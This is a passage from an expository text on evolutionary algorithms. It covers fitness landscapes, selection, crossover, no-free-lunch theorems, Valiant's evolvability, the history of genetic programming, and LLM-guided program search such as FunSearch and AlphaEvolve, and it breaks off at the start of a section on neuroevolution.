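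The third score creates a local optimum, a variant that scores at least as high as its neighbours. A table with 97 correct answers can improve only by correcting all three mistakes at once while changing nothing else, which has a chance of about 1 in 2.7 million. Doerr estimates that crossing such a gap generally takes about nᵏ tries, where n is the number of answers in the table and k is the number of changes needed at once. Here n is 100, so each extra change multiplies the number of tries by roughly 100.

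The last score in the table is deceptive, meaning that it rises as the search moves away from the best variant. The (1+1) EA climbs to the variant with every answer wrong, and then has to flip all 100 answers in a single copy. This takes about nⁿ tries, far more than blind guessing. Larger mutations help in such cases, but Doerr notes that flipping many answers is useful mainly for leaving local optima and does little for ordinary climbing. A version of the algorithm called the fast (1+1) EA therefore draws a new mutation rate for each copy, usually small but sometimes very large. On any landscape, it needs at most about 2ⁿ tries multiplied by a modest power of n, so it can't do vastly worse than guessing.

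A plateau is a region where neighbours have equal scores. The (1+1) EA accepts a copy that scores the same as its parent, so it can wander across a plateau. These neutral changes give the search no direction, but they can bring it to a place where an improvement is one step away. If the algorithm rejected ties under pass/fail scoring, it would stay at its starting table, with about 50 wrong answers, until it happened to flip exactly those 50 at once, which would take more than 10¹⁰⁰ tries.

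Obstacles can also combine. *Theoretical Analysis of Stochastic Search Algorithms* (2017) considers a plateau with a gap on its far side. The search has to wander to the edge and jump from there, but it may drift back before a jump succeeds. A safe bound on the total time therefore multiplies the time for the plateau by the time for the gap instead of adding them.

### Choosing the parents

An algorithm with a larger population needs a rule for choosing parents. Giving each variant a chance proportional to its score works badly when the scores are close. Between a table with 81 correct answers and one with 80, the better one would be chosen only 50.3% of the time. Mutating a table with 80 correct answers spoils 0.8 of them and corrects 0.2 of the wrong ones on average, for a net loss of 0.6 points. Selection has to be strong enough to make up for this loss. Doerr lists several proofs that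 algorithms with proportional selection, or with selection that is too weak in other ways, need exponential or nearly exponential time.

Most alternatives use only the order of the scores, so a lead of one point counts as much as a lead of fifty. Truncation selection keeps a fixed number of the best variants and discards the rest. Rank selection gives each variant a chance of becoming a parent that depends on its rank. Tournament selection draws a few variants at random and makes the best of them a parent. Larger tournaments make selection stronger, because a weak variant is more likely to be drawn alongside a better one.

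Elitism means always keeping the best variant unchanged. The (1+1) EA is elitist, so its score never falls. A non-elitist algorithm might make several copies, discard the parent and continue from the best copy. It then needs enough copies that at least one is usually as good as the parent. Doerr's threshold for efficient search is about ten copies when n = 100, which leaves about a 1% chance that all of them differ from the parent. However, an elitist search with a population of one can never accept a slightly lower score to reach a higher one elsewhere.

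Larger populations don't always reduce the number of tries. Witt showed that when the score is the number of correct answers, no algorithm that relies on this kind of mutation alone can beat the (1+1) EA by more than a small margin, regardless of its population size or how it chooses parents. Populations are more likely to help on landscapes with local optima, where different variants can explore different places, and in algorithms that use crossover.

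### Crossover and the diversity it needs

For a table of answers, crossover can take each answer at random from one of two parents. Suppose the score has the gap from 97 to 100, and the search has found two tables with 97 correct answers. One has the first three answers wrong, and the other has the next three wrong. Their child inherits the 94 answers that both have right, and has an even chance of inheriting the right answer for each of the other six. It is therefore perfect with probability 1/2⁶, or 1 in 64, while mutation alone would need about 2.7 million tries.

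Crossover can't correct mistakes that both parents share. Selection tends to give parents the same mistakes, because it fills the population with copies of a few ancestors. For example, if we ignore mutation and nothing better appears, the descendants of the single best variant in a population of 100 with tournaments of two make up more than 90% of the population after about eight generations.

*Parent Selection Mechanisms in Elitist Crossover-Based Algorithms* (2026) reports that in most earlier proofs about such gaps, mutation first spreads the population over many local optima, and crossover then combines two of them. Some researchers analysed ordinary algorithms, while others added mechanisms that produce diversity faster or preserve it for longer. This work led to a common belief that crossover doesn't create diversity and may even prevent it.

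Crossover provably makes a large difference on some problems. *Probabilistic analysis of the (1+1)-evolutionary algorithm* (Hwang, Panholzer and colleagues, 2014) cites a result by Jansen and Wegener in which an algorithm with crossover takes only polynomial time (a fixed power of n), while the (1+1) EA takes exponential time. The paper also gives a more natural example, finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network, where an algorithm with crossover takes on the order of n³ log n tries, compared with n⁴ for the (1+1) EA.

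*Diversity-Preserving Exploitation of Crossover* (2025) adds that crossover also speeds up simple climbing, though by less. But some of the best-known examples are artificial problems that researchers designed to suit crossover. Crossover also makes the members of a population more alike, which makes later crossovers less useful. This doesn't matter on the gap landscape, because the first success ends the search, but in a longer search the population has to become diverse again before crossover can help a second time.

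Crossover seems worth using when different parts of a variant contribute separately to its score and the population contains different partial solutions, though neither condition holds for every encoding.

### The 101st example and "no free lunch"

After about a thousand tries, the table has the correct answer for all 100 of its examples, but it has no entry for a 101st. Adding a blank entry wouldn't help, because selection can't improve an entry that doesn't affect the score.

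The threshold unit for bees and threes can classify new pictures because it applies the same weights to every picture. Its accuracy on them depends on how well the encoding suits the task, which here means how well a weighted sum of yellow and white separates bees from threes. Selection can find a variant that fits the examples, but whether that variant generalises depends on the encoding and on which of the fitting variants the search tends to reach.

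There is a more general limit on what any search can achieve without assumptions. In *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Wolpert and Macready (1997) consider a finite set of variants and every possible way of assigning scores to them. For any two search algorithms a₁ and a₂,

Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂),

where the sum runs over all possible score assignments f, and d is the sequence of scores that a search sees in its first m tries. Repeated tests of the same variant don't count. Averaged over all landscapes, every algorithm therefore does equally well, including blind guessing and an algorithm that always builds on the worst variant it has found.

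This is because averaging over all landscapes is like giving each variant an independent random score. The scores seen so far then reveal nothing about the other variants, so it doesn't matter which one the algorithm tries next. The table of 100 answers shows how rare helpful landscapes are in this collection. With 101 possible scores for each of the 2¹⁰⁰ variants, there are 101 to the power 2¹⁰⁰ landscapes. Only 2¹⁰⁰ of them, one for each answer key, score every variant by its number of correct answers.

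A similar theorem applies to learning from examples. Suppose all ways of labelling 101 examples yes or no are equally likely. Among those that agree with the first 100 labels, exactly half label the last example yes, so any classifier has a 50% chance of labelling it correctly. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) shows that this changes if simpler labellings, those that shorter programs can produce, are more likely. Some learning methods then do well on all structured problems, though the ones in the proof are only computable in the limit, meaning that a computer can approach their answers but never be sure of having reached them.

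The usual reply to these theorems is that real problems don't resemble a random draw from all possible problems. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls the assumption that they do "misguided". *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (2023) argues that the learning problems people care about share a lot of structure, and that neural networks are well suited to it.

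Wolpert and Macready had already agreed that no practitioner faces a uniform mixture of problems. But they argued that structure justifies a particular algorithm only if the structure is known and the algorithm uses it. A defence of evolutionary algorithms therefore has to show both that real problems have structure and that similar variants tend to have similar scores. People can check the second claim for a particular encoding by mutating some variants and scoring them.

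### What can evolve in a reasonable time

Valiant (2009), in *Evolvability*, asked which functions selection can find without an unreasonable amount of time or luck. He was mainly interested in biology, but his definitions apply to any classifier. Each input x consists of n features that are either present or absent. An ideal function f gives the best answer to each input, +1 for yes and −1 for no. The performance of a classifier r is

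Perf(r) = Σ f(x)·r(x)·D(x),

where the sum runs over all inputs and D(x) is the probability of meeting x. This is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, so it is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for coin tossing. It covers every input that may occur, unlike the score of the 100-answer table, so a classifier with high performance also generalises.

One generation goes as follows:

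```
generate a limited number of mutants of r
estimate the performance of r and each mutant on random examples
if some mutants beat r by at least a tolerance t:
    choose one of these beneficial mutants at random
otherwise:
    choose at random among the neutral ones, within t of r (including r)
```

A class of functions is evolvable if this works for every ideal function in the class, from any starting classifier and for any permitted error ε. The performance must exceed 1 − ε with probability greater than 1 − ε. The numbers of mutants, examples and generations must stay below some polynomial in n and 1/ε, such as n²/ε, which rules out exponential quantities like 2ⁿ. Selection may use only each mutant's overall performance, not which examples it got wrong.

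Valiant proved that monotone conjunctions are evolvable when all inputs are equally likely. A monotone conjunction outputs yes when every feature in some set is present, as in "yellow and striped". Each mutation adds, removes or swaps one feature in the current set, so with n features there are about n² mutants to test.

Suppose the ideal set has three features and the search starts from an empty set, which accepts every input and is wrong on 7/8 of them. Adding a correct feature reduces the error to 3/8. Adding an irrelevant one reduces it to 1/2, because accepting fewer inputs is already an improvement, so the search may pick up irrelevant features. But as long as a correct feature is missing, adding it or swapping it in for an irrelevant one improves performance. Once all the correct features are present, removing an irrelevant one also improves performance. The classifier can therefore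 always improve by small steps until it is perfect.

Valiant also had to ensure that improvements were large enough to measure. Each extra feature halves the number of inputs that the classifier labels positive, so changes to a very long conjunction have almost no effect on performance. He therefore limited the length to about log₂(n/ε) features, plus a constant. The search needs on the order of n log(n/ε) generations, but the number of examples for each test in his proof is of order (n/ε)⁶. For n = 10 features and an error of ε = 0.1, that is already about 10¹², so an evolvable class can still require a very large number of examples. The inputs don't all have to be equally likely. Diochnos (2021), in *On the Evolvability of Monotone Conjunctions with an Evolutionary Mutation Mechanism*, notes that Valiant's algorithm also converges efficiently when each feature is present independently with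 some other fixed probability.

Parity functions are not evolvable. A parity function outputs yes if an odd number of the features in a hidden set are present. The function for features 1 and 3 agrees with the function for feature 1 alone whenever feature 3 is absent and disagrees whenever it is present, so the two agree on exactly half of all inputs. The same is true of the functions for any two different sets. A parity classifier that is wrong about a single feature therefore has a performance of 0, as does one that is wrong about all of them. The landscape is pass/fail again, even though the score now gives credit for each correct answer.

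Encoding the classifiers differently doesn't help with parity functions. Valiant's proof relies on a theorem by Michael Kearns about statistical queries, which are questions about averages over many examples. The theorem shows that no efficient method can learn parity functions from such queries, whatever form its classifiers take.

Parity is nevertheless easy to learn from individual examples. Each labelled example gives an equation about the hidden set, and a computer can solve the equations once it has slightly more examples than features. With 100 features, a little over 100 examples are usually enough to pick out the right set from 2¹⁰⁰ possibilities. An evolutionary algorithm cannot do this, because averaging the examples into a single score discards the individual equations.

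As *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (2020) explains, Vitaly Feldman showed in 2008 that a class is evolvable in Valiant's model exactly when an efficient algorithm can learn it from correlational statistical queries. In such a query, the learner chooses any function φ and receives the average of φ(x)·f(x) over all inputs, accurate to within some tolerance. Every evolvable class can be learned this way because a classifier's performance is itself a correlation with f. To prove the converse, Feldman constructed an evolutionary algorithm that simulates the answers to the queries. Its mutation rule can be much more elaborate than flipping a bit, because the model allows any rule that a computer can carry out efficiently.

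Feldman's equivalence still holds if the ideal function changes slowly during the search, according to *Evolution with Drifting Targets* (2010). How performance is measured matters more. *A Complete Characterization of Statistical Query Learning with Applications to Evolvability* (2010) describes classifiers that output any number between −1 and 1 and lose performance in proportion to the square of their error. This more detailed score allows some classes to evolve that cannot evolve with yes/no answers. Conjunctions then evolve under every distribution of inputs, without performance ever falling. Parity still cannot evolve, because Kearns's theorem covers all statistical queries. *Simulating Evolvability as a Learning Algorithm* (2025) tested Valiant's model in simulation, and the results agreed with the earlier proofs.

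Crossover can't make parity evolvable either. Valiant treats a whole population as one long genome, so splicing parts of its members together is another kind of mutation. Crossover may still speed up a search, as it does on the gap landscape.

According to Valiant, complicated mechanisms can evolve despite such limits because they evolve in stages. Simple functions evolve first, and their outputs become inputs to the next layer. Each layer has to be beneficial on its own. For example, a parity function of 100 features can be built as a chain of 99 two-input parities. The first link is easy to find because 100 features form only 4,950 pairs, and a search can test them all. But this works only if each link has its own score, and writing those scores requires already knowing the hidden set.

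## Evolving programs and rules that classify

A table of answers or a list of weights is easy to mutate, because any change produces another valid table or list, and changing one answer leaves the others alone. Programs are much harder to mutate. If a random change deletes a bracket, the program usually won't run. If it does run, one changed instruction near the start can alter everything that follows, so a nearly exact copy may not inherit its parent's behavior, and the search is back to guessing. Researchers have tried many encodings since the 1950s to avoid these two kinds of damage, and more recently they have had language models write the changes.

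The idea is slightly older. In *Genetic Programming*, McDermott and O'Reilly (2012) trace it to Alan Turing, who wrote in 1948 of a "genetical or evolutionary search". In 1950 he compared changes to a learning machine with mutations, and the experimenter's judgment with natural selection, so a person would do the scoring rather than a computer.

### Friedberg's machine-code learner

Richard Friedberg, a second-year medical student at Harvard, tried the idea on an IBM 704 computer in the summer of 1957. *Friedberg Finds Computer Shows Ability to 'Learn'*, a January 1958 news report in The Harvard Crimson, describes a simulated computer called "Herman", a "Learner" that changed Herman's program and a "Teacher" that checked the results. The Learner and Teacher resemble the builder and teacher bots in Grey's video from sixty years later.

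Herman was so simple that its program stayed valid after any change. It had 64 one-bit storage places for data and a program of exactly 64 instructions. Each 14-bit instruction used two bits to select one of four elementary operations and the other twelve to give two six-bit addresses. Every 14-bit pattern was therefore a valid instruction, and the Learner could put any of the 16,384 patterns in any location. A program could still loop forever, so the Teacher counted a run that took too long as a failure.

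The Learner selected individual instructions rather than whole programs. For each location it kept two candidate instructions, one in use and one in reserve, with a running record of how well each had done. When a run succeeded, all 64 instructions in use got credit. After failures, the Learner compared records and sometimes swapped in a reserve instruction. It also occasionally replaced a candidate with a new random one. Friedberg described the principle as choosing, for each location, the instruction most often associated with a successful result.

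One task was to compute the AND of two stored bits and put the result in an assigned place. This is about the smallest possible classifier, since the answer is yes if both bits are 1 and no otherwise. The machine learned a few such tasks, but it made several hundred thousand errors before its first success on one of the simplest, and it took about a thousand times longer than drawing complete programs at random would have. Friedberg reported only "limited success" and told The Harvard Crimson, "I am not satisfied by the way it came about."

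One reason selection can do worse than chance is that each step may change too little of the program. Most programs that differ from a failing program in one instruction also fail, so the Learner gained very little information from consecutive trials, and its search was slow. It would need 64 single replacements to try as many new instructions as one completely random program contains.

The other reason is that credit did not go to the instructions that earned it. Suppose three instructions together compute the AND and the other 61 do nothing useful. A success raises the record of all 64 equally. If the Learner then replaces one of the three, the other two become useless but keep their good records. An instruction in machine code is rarely good or bad by itself, so scoring each one separately measured little.

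In the second part of *A Learning Machine*, Friedberg, Dunham and North (1959) made a series of changes, compared machines with and without the scoring of instructions, and concluded that scoring can help. With some useful instructions supplied at the start, the improved system was only slightly slower than blind guessing. This is weak evidence of learning, because a learning mechanism should at least beat chance, and most of the improvements made the search more like guessing by making its steps larger.

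They had more success when they divided a problem into parts and solved the parts in order of difficulty. In a contemporary estimate, a task takes N attempts on average, and a new task consists of two such tasks with no credit for doing only one. If the two successes are independent, the chance of both is 1/N × 1/N, so the expected number of attempts rises from N to N². With N at several hundred thousand, this came to perhaps a million hours of computer time. If the computer can score the halves separately, the expected total is only 2N attempts. But someone has to know what the halves are, as with the chain of two-input parities in Valiant's account.

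### States, bit strings, rules and trees

In the 1960s, Lawrence Fogel evolved finite-state machines instead. Such a machine is always in one of a few states, and when it reads an input symbol, a table determines which symbol it outputs and which state it enters next. Fogel's mutations added a state, deleted one, changed an output, redirected a transition or chose a new starting state. Every mutation produced a working machine, and a small change often had a small effect because each table entry applies to only one state and one input. McDermott and O'Reilly call this probably the first successful genetic programming, in the broad sense of evolving anything executable. They also credit Fogel with the first explicit description of crossover for programs, in 1967, though this line of work seldom used it.

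The usual task was to predict the next symbol in a sequence. In one experiment, the machines read the whole numbers in order and had to predict whether the next one was prime. The score rewarded correct answers and slightly penalised extra states. The search eventually settled on a single-state machine that always answered "not prime", which is correct for most numbers.

Evolution strategies began at about the same time, when engineers in Berlin made random changes to physical shapes and measurements. At the University of Michigan, John Holland developed genetic algorithms, in which variants are usually bit strings of fixed length and crossover is the main source of variation. The simplest crossover cuts two strings at the same place and exchanges their ends. Mutation and crossover always produce valid bit strings, but the programmer has to decide what each bit means, and the fixed length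 limits how complex a variant can be.

Holland and his colleagues then used genetic algorithms to evolve rules, in what they called learning classifier systems. A "classifier" in these systems is a single rule, though the whole set of rules does the classifying. Suppose three bits record whether a picture is yellow, is striped and shows wings. The rule "11# → bee" applies to any yellow, striped picture, because # matches both 0 and 1. Changing a 1 to # makes a rule slightly more general, so small changes to a rule's text usually make small changes to what it covers.

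Friedberg's problem of sharing credit among parts returns when each variant is a single rule, because the rules compete to reproduce but have to cooperate to classify. In Holland's system, a rule that fired passed part of its accumulated credit to the rules that had enabled it to fire. Stephen Smith avoided the problem in 1980 by treating a complete list of rules as one variant, so that selection acted on the whole list. His lists could vary in length, and McDermott and O'Reilly mention maze navigation and poker as applications.

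Richard Forsyth's BEAGLE (1981) was built for classification from the start. It varied logical expressions over the recorded features, such as "the refractive index exceeds some value and there is no barium", and scored them on labelled cases. The documentation for a widely used dataset of glass fragments gives results for a later commercial version, which misclassified 29 of 163 pieces of window glass when deciding whether each was made by the float process. The nearest-neighbour method, which copies the label of the most similar known case, misclassified 28, and discriminant analysis, a standard statistical method, misclassified 43.

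Michael Cramer (1985) wanted to evolve general programs and first wrote them as flat lists of whole numbers. Any list could be decoded into a program, but changing one number could make the program run a completely different statement. Cramer therefore switched to trees, in which each instruction contains the instructions it depends on, so crossover could move a complete piece of program from one parent to another. The search evolved a program that multiplies two numbers, which was little more than a proof of concept.

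### Koza's tree programs

John Koza, who had studied at Michigan, developed this approach into a field. His 1992 book, also called *Genetic Programming*, applied one method to dozens of problems that had previously needed separate techniques.

A Koza program is a tree. Its leaves come from a terminal set, which contains the inputs and sometimes constants. The other nodes come from a function set, such as AND, OR and NOT, or the arithmetic operations. The computer evaluates the tree from the leaves upwards, and the value at the root is the program's answer. Koza worked in Lisp, where programs are nested lists, so the search could edit a program as data and then run it.

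To make sure that every possible tree runs, Koza required each function to accept any value that a terminal or another function can produce. Division, for example, needs a rule for dividing by zero, and Koza's version returns 1. This requirement eliminates the first kind of damage. Other versions of genetic programming give each value a type and allow crossover to exchange only pieces of the same type.

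Subtree crossover picks a random node in each parent and swaps the two nodes, along with everything below them. A subtree that reads only the inputs computes the same thing wherever it is placed, so the child has a reasonable chance of keeping something useful. Subtree mutation replaces a randomly chosen subtree with a new random one. Koza mostly did without mutation because, according to McDermott and O'Reilly, he wanted to make clear that the method was different from random search. In a typical run, crossover produced 90% of each new generation and the rest were exact copies. A parent's chance of selection depended on its score.

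As an example, suppose six labelled pictures have three yes-or-no features.

| Picture | Yellow | Striped | Winged | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | bee |
| 2 | yes | yes | no | bee |
| 3 | yes | no | yes | bee |
| 4 | yes | no | no | three |
| 5 | no | yes | no | three |
| 6 | no | no | yes | three |

The terminal set is {yellow, striped, winged} and the function set is {AND, OR, NOT}. An expression labels an example "bee" when it evaluates to true, and its score is the number of examples it labels correctly. Generation 0 consists of four random trees, and crossover produces the later generations. The random choices here are picked to keep the example short.

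| Generation | Expression | Wrong on pictures | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | striped AND winged | 2, 3 | 4 |
| 0 | yellow AND (NOT winged) | 1, 3, 4 | 3 |
| 0 | striped OR (NOT winged) | 3, 4, 5 | 3 |
| 0 | NOT yellow | 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 | 1 |
| 1 | yellow AND striped | 3 | 5 |
| 1 | (NOT winged) AND winged | 1, 2, 3 | 3 |
| 1 | striped OR winged | 5, 6 | 4 |
| 1 | striped AND (NOT winged) | 1, 3, 5 | 3 |
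| 2 | yellow AND (striped OR winged) | none | 6 |
| 2 | striped | 3, 5 | 4 |

Selection drops "NOT yellow", the worst of the first four trees. Crossover then pairs the best tree with each of the other two. The first crossover swaps "striped" from the best tree with "NOT winged" from the second tree. One child, "yellow AND striped", scores higher than both parents. The other is a contradiction, so it always outputs "three". The second crossover swaps "winged" and "NOT winged", producing the other two trees of generation 1.

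The two best trees of generation 1 become the next parents. Crossover replaces "striped" in "yellow AND striped" with the whole of "striped OR winged". The resulting child, "yellow AND (striped OR winged)", gets a perfect score. Each parent has three nodes, so there are nine possible pairs of cutting points, and only this pair produces a perfect child.

One of Koza's benchmarks, the 11-multiplexer, is a larger classification problem of the same kind. Each input has three address bits and eight data bits. The address bits, read as a binary number from 0 to 7, give the position of the data bit whose value is the correct answer. There are 2¹¹ = 2,048 possible inputs, and a program's score was the number it answered correctly. The function set was {AND, OR, NOT, IF}, where IF takes three arguments and returns the second if the first is true and the third otherwise.

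In the run that Koza describes in detail, the population was 4,000. The best program in generation 0 scored 1,280 out of 2,048, and a program in generation 9 got a perfect score. The search had tested about 40,000 programs by then. There are 2²⁰⁴⁸, or roughly 10⁶¹⁶, ways to answer yes or no to 2,048 inputs, and only one is right.

The fitness landscape makes the search much easier. A program that always returns the same data bit reads the correct bit in 1/8 of cases and is right by luck in half of the rest, for a score of 1,152. One IF that tests an address bit can raise the share of correct readings to 1/4 and the score to 1,280. A second level of IFs raises the score to 1,536, and a third makes it perfect. Every partial solution earns credit, and a subtree that handles half of the addresses remains useful when crossover moves it under a new IF. People also gave the search a good start by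 including IF in the function set. Because Koza scored the programs on every possible input, the run does not measure generalisation.

Parity has no such series of steps, and plain trees soon ran into trouble with it. Koza later allowed a tree to contain subroutines that evolve along with the main program, which can call them repeatedly, so a two-input parity subroutine has to evolve only once. He used this method to evolve programs that compute the parity of up to eleven inputs. The result shows how much a suitable encoding can help with small problems. It is consistent with Valiant's theorem, which concerns how the required computing resources grow as inputs are added.

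McDermott and O'Reilly describe Cartesian genetic programming, which uses an encoding that, like trees, stays valid. It represents a program as a list of integers in groups of three. In each group, two integers specify where a node gets its inputs and the third specifies which function it applies. Mutation changes single integers. Nodes that nothing else uses can change without affecting the score, so the search can drift across plateaus until one of these nodes becomes useful.

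### Why the programs keep growing

Evolved trees tend to grow long after their scores have stopped improving, and most of the extra code does nothing. Researchers call this bloat. The self-contradicting expression from the example shows how it can happen. Take the perfect tree and extend it to

[yellow AND (striped OR winged)] OR [((NOT winged) AND winged) AND X],

where X is any expression at all. The second bracket is always false, so X never affects the answer. Without X this tree has 11 nodes. If X has 33, three quarters of all random cuts fall inside X, where crossover can't do any harm. The children of such a tree usually score as well as it does, while the children of the compact version often lose something important. Over many generations the padded trees therefore leave more good descendants, although the padding never raised anyone's score.

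This explanation is probably incomplete. Many more large programs than small ones produce any given behaviour, so a search that drifts among equally good programs tends to drift towards large ones. Crossover alone can't cause the growth, because swapping subtrees leaves the two children with the same total number of nodes as their parents. But it makes some children very small and others large. The very small ones usually score badly and selection removes them, which raises the average size.

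Langdon and Banzhaf (2019), in *Faster Genetic Programming GPquick via multicore and Advanced Vector Extensions*, ran this process for up to a million generations to fit a polynomial of degree six. The polynomial can be written on one line, but crossover produced programs with almost 400 million instructions. Their software carried out up to 139 billion program operations per second on a single server. At that speed, a program of this size takes about three milliseconds per example.

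Most practitioners limit program size. Koza rejected children more than 17 levels deep. Another method is to select for small size as well as accuracy, so that a larger program survives only if it is also more accurate. Limits have drawbacks too, since programs that have filled the permitted space with useless code have little room for anything new.

In both bloat and overfitting, long searches make the variants more complicated, but either can occur without the other. Extra code that never changes an answer can't hurt accuracy on new examples, while extra code that does change answers may fit chance patterns in the training examples.

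### How the evolved classifiers compare

Recent results put genetic programming somewhere in the middle among classification methods, though few of the comparisons are clean. *Exploring symbolic regression and genetic algorithms for astronomical object classification* (2025) reports 91.0% accuracy for an evolved formula that classifies objects in the sky. Naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic method, reached 63.29%, and random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, reached 97.56%.

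These figures can't all come from the same test data. The study also gives Cohen's kappa, which corrects accuracy for agreement by chance:

κ = (accuracy − c) / (1 − c),

where c is the agreement expected from the class frequencies alone. The evolved formula has a kappa of 0.81, which makes c about 0.53. Random forest has a kappa of only 0.622 despite its higher accuracy, which makes c about 0.94. That is possible only if at least 93% of its test objects belonged to one class, and with such a mixture a classifier that is 91% accurate can't reach a kappa of 0.81. So neither the formula's win over naive Bayes nor its loss to random forest tells us much.

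Evolution has a clearer advantage over greedy methods, at least in principle. A decision tree classifies by applying a series of tests, and the standard algorithm, CART, chooses each test for its immediate benefit. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) compares trees on a small extract from the Titanic's passenger list. A tree found by a genetic algorithm performed 5% better than a CART tree of the same size, even though that version of CART looked ahead. The evolved tree tested the fare first. That test helps little by itself, so CART didn't start with it and had to repeat it further down. Evolution can find such combinations because it selects trees by their overall performance. This is one small example, and the same work notes that evolution takes a lot of computation and often has difficulty with data that have many features.

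*Random Symbolic Boosting* (2026) builds models from formulas without evolving them. It generates formula trees at random and adds them to a model one after another, with no crossover or mutation. Each addition corrects some of the remaining errors, and a standard fitting procedure sets the weights. In a large benchmark against 31 other algorithms, the method ranked 11th on two-class tasks and 13th on tasks with more classes. It beat random forest on the two-class tasks but ranked below XGBoost and LightGBM, two widely used methods that build many decision trees in sequence. On a separate benchmark for fitting formulas, Operon, a well-known genetic programming system, was more accurate but considerably slower.

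Random Symbolic Boosting still accumulates improvements without inheritance between programs, because each new formula builds on a fitted sum of the earlier ones. Its results suggest that many evolved classifiers would do nearly as well if the search drew their parts at random and fitted the weights properly. Papers that claim a benefit from evolution ought to include such a baseline. Another common reason for evolving formulas is that people may be able to read them, but evolved formulas aren't always readable.

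### Evolving a training method from basic operations

The variants can also be complete training methods instead of finished classifiers, as in *AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang, So and colleagues, 2020). Each variant had one part to set up memory, one to predict a label and one to learn from an example. All three started empty. Mutations inserted or removed an instruction, changed one of its arguments or rewrote a whole part at random. The instructions were elementary mathematical operations on numbers, vectors and matrices, with no ready-made neural networks or gradients.

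The computer scored each variant on several small tasks by running the variant's learning part on training examples and then measuring its predictions on other examples. One important task was to tell apart two classes of CIFAR-10 photographs, reduced to short lists of numbers. The computer chose each parent by tournament and replaced the oldest variant with each new one.

Starting from nothing, the search found linear classifiers and then two-layer neural networks trained by gradient descent, the main competitor to training by selection. The best evolved method also multiplied pairs of inputs together, added noise to the data and averaged the weights over time, all of which resemble techniques that people had invented. It reached about 84.1% accuracy on held-out pictures, compared with 82.2% for a hand-designed two-layer network and 77.7% for a linear classifier.

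Blind variation worked here because candidates were quick to test. Good methods were sometimes as rare as one in 10¹² candidates even for trivial tasks, but a single processor core could try thousands of variants a second on the small tasks. Training one modern network takes far longer than testing one of these variants, so a blind search at full scale would take too long.

### When a language model writes the changes

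Standard operators change a program without regard to what it means. *Decision Tree Induction Through LLMs via Semantically-Aware Evolution* (2025) describes ordinary crossover and mutation as uniform random draws from all the trees that the operator can produce. Variation is "blind" in that the score affects which parents reproduce but not where the cut falls. Most possible changes to a working program are bad, so most of the time spent producing and testing children is wasted.

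The method in that work replaces the random draws with a language model. For crossover, the model receives several decision trees with their scores and writes a new one intended to reach a stated higher score. For mutation, the method favours trees that differ from those already in the population. The computer then scores the new trees on the labelled examples as usual, so the result is still an ordinary decision tree.

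The model can use the meanings of the features, whereas a standard operator treats "age" and "fare" as interchangeable symbols. A model trained on text about the Titanic may well suggest splitting on the fare at the root, which the genetic algorithm found through selection. This training also makes results on famous data sets harder to interpret, because the text may include analyses of the same examples. Private or newly collected data are therefore a better test.

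*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain, Novikov and colleagues, 2023) had already applied this approach to mathematics with a system called FunSearch. People wrote the fixed part of a program and left one function for the system to evolve. Each prompt contained a few high-scoring versions of the function in order of score, and the language model wrote the next version. The system ran it, discarded it if it failed, and otherwise stored it with its score. The system kept several separate populations to preserve diversity, and periodically replaced the worst of them with offspring of the better ones.

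FunSearch's best-known result is a set of 512 points in an eight-dimensional grid, with three values along each dimension, such that no three points lie on a line. The previous record was 496. The search needed on the order of a million samples from the model, most of them useless. FunSearch evolved the code for building the set rather than the set itself, and a short program can describe a large regular object that would be nearly impossible to find point by point.

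*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ, Eisenberger et al., 2025) extended this from one function to whole files of code. The system's language models propose edits to marked sections, and their prompts can include earlier programs, their scores and written information about the problem. Tests that need little compute remove obviously bad candidates before more demanding tests begin. Thousands of samples were often enough, partly because the models were stronger.

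AlphaEvolve evolved a training method. People gave it a program that uses gradient descent to search for faster ways to multiply small matrices. AlphaEvolve used selection to evolve this program, including how it chose starting values, what its loss measured, how gradient descent updated the numbers and when it added noise. The evolved program found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, while Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs 49.

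AlphaEvolve keeps most of the original loop. It maintains a population of programs, scores each variant by running it, chooses high-scoring parents more often and builds later programs from earlier ones. Novikov and colleagues tested whether building on earlier programs was necessary by having the model work from the same starting program every time. Results got worse on the tasks they tried, so inheritance still helped even with a good language model.

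A language model improves the odds that each step is useful, because it has learned from a great deal of code which changes programmers make and what they are for. It can rename a variable everywhere at once, or replace a sorting method with another that does the same job. In a search that mutates program trees, such a coordinated change might need a dozen simultaneous mutations. The model therefore gives each program different neighbours in the score landscape, and more of them are worth testing. Its proposals are still partly random, and the computer still has to run each program to test whether it works.

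Each attempt takes much more computation, however, because a language model has to generate hundreds or thousands of tokens, whereas a mutation in AutoML-Zero took almost no time. Language models also tend to repeat familiar ideas, so a search can lose diversity even when every program's code looks different. Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025) addressed both problems in *ShinkaEvolve*, which rejects proposals that are too similar to existing programs and learns which of several language models to use. After trying about 150 programs, it beat AlphaEvolve's result for packing circles into a square. It also evolved a new loss term for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to only a few of their component networks. The term encourages the model to spread the work among those networks.

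*Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) also evolves training methods. Li, Schultz, Hennes and Lanctot used AlphaEvolve to rewrite algorithms that learn to play games with hidden information, such as poker. These algorithms track how much better each alternative move would have done. The evolved versions changed how quickly the algorithms discount old experience, and they did well on games not used in the search.

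In all these systems, the language model stays the same throughout a run. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses the scores of the proposed programs to train the model further, by reinforcement learning, while it works on the problem. A successful program then serves as material for later programs and also changes the weights of the model that writes them, so the source of variation changes during a run, which it never did in Koza's method.

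## Evolving the weights and wiring of neural networks

Neuroevolution refers to evolutionary algorithms whose variants are neural networks. Some searches keep the wiring fixed and evolve only the weights. Others also evolve the wiring, meaning which units exist and which of them are connected. In architecture search, selection chooses only the network's design, such as the number and kinds of its layers, and gradient descent trains each candidate's weights before the candidate is scored. Image classifiers reported as "evolved" often come from architecture search, so gradient descent found their weights.

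### Mutating millions of weights

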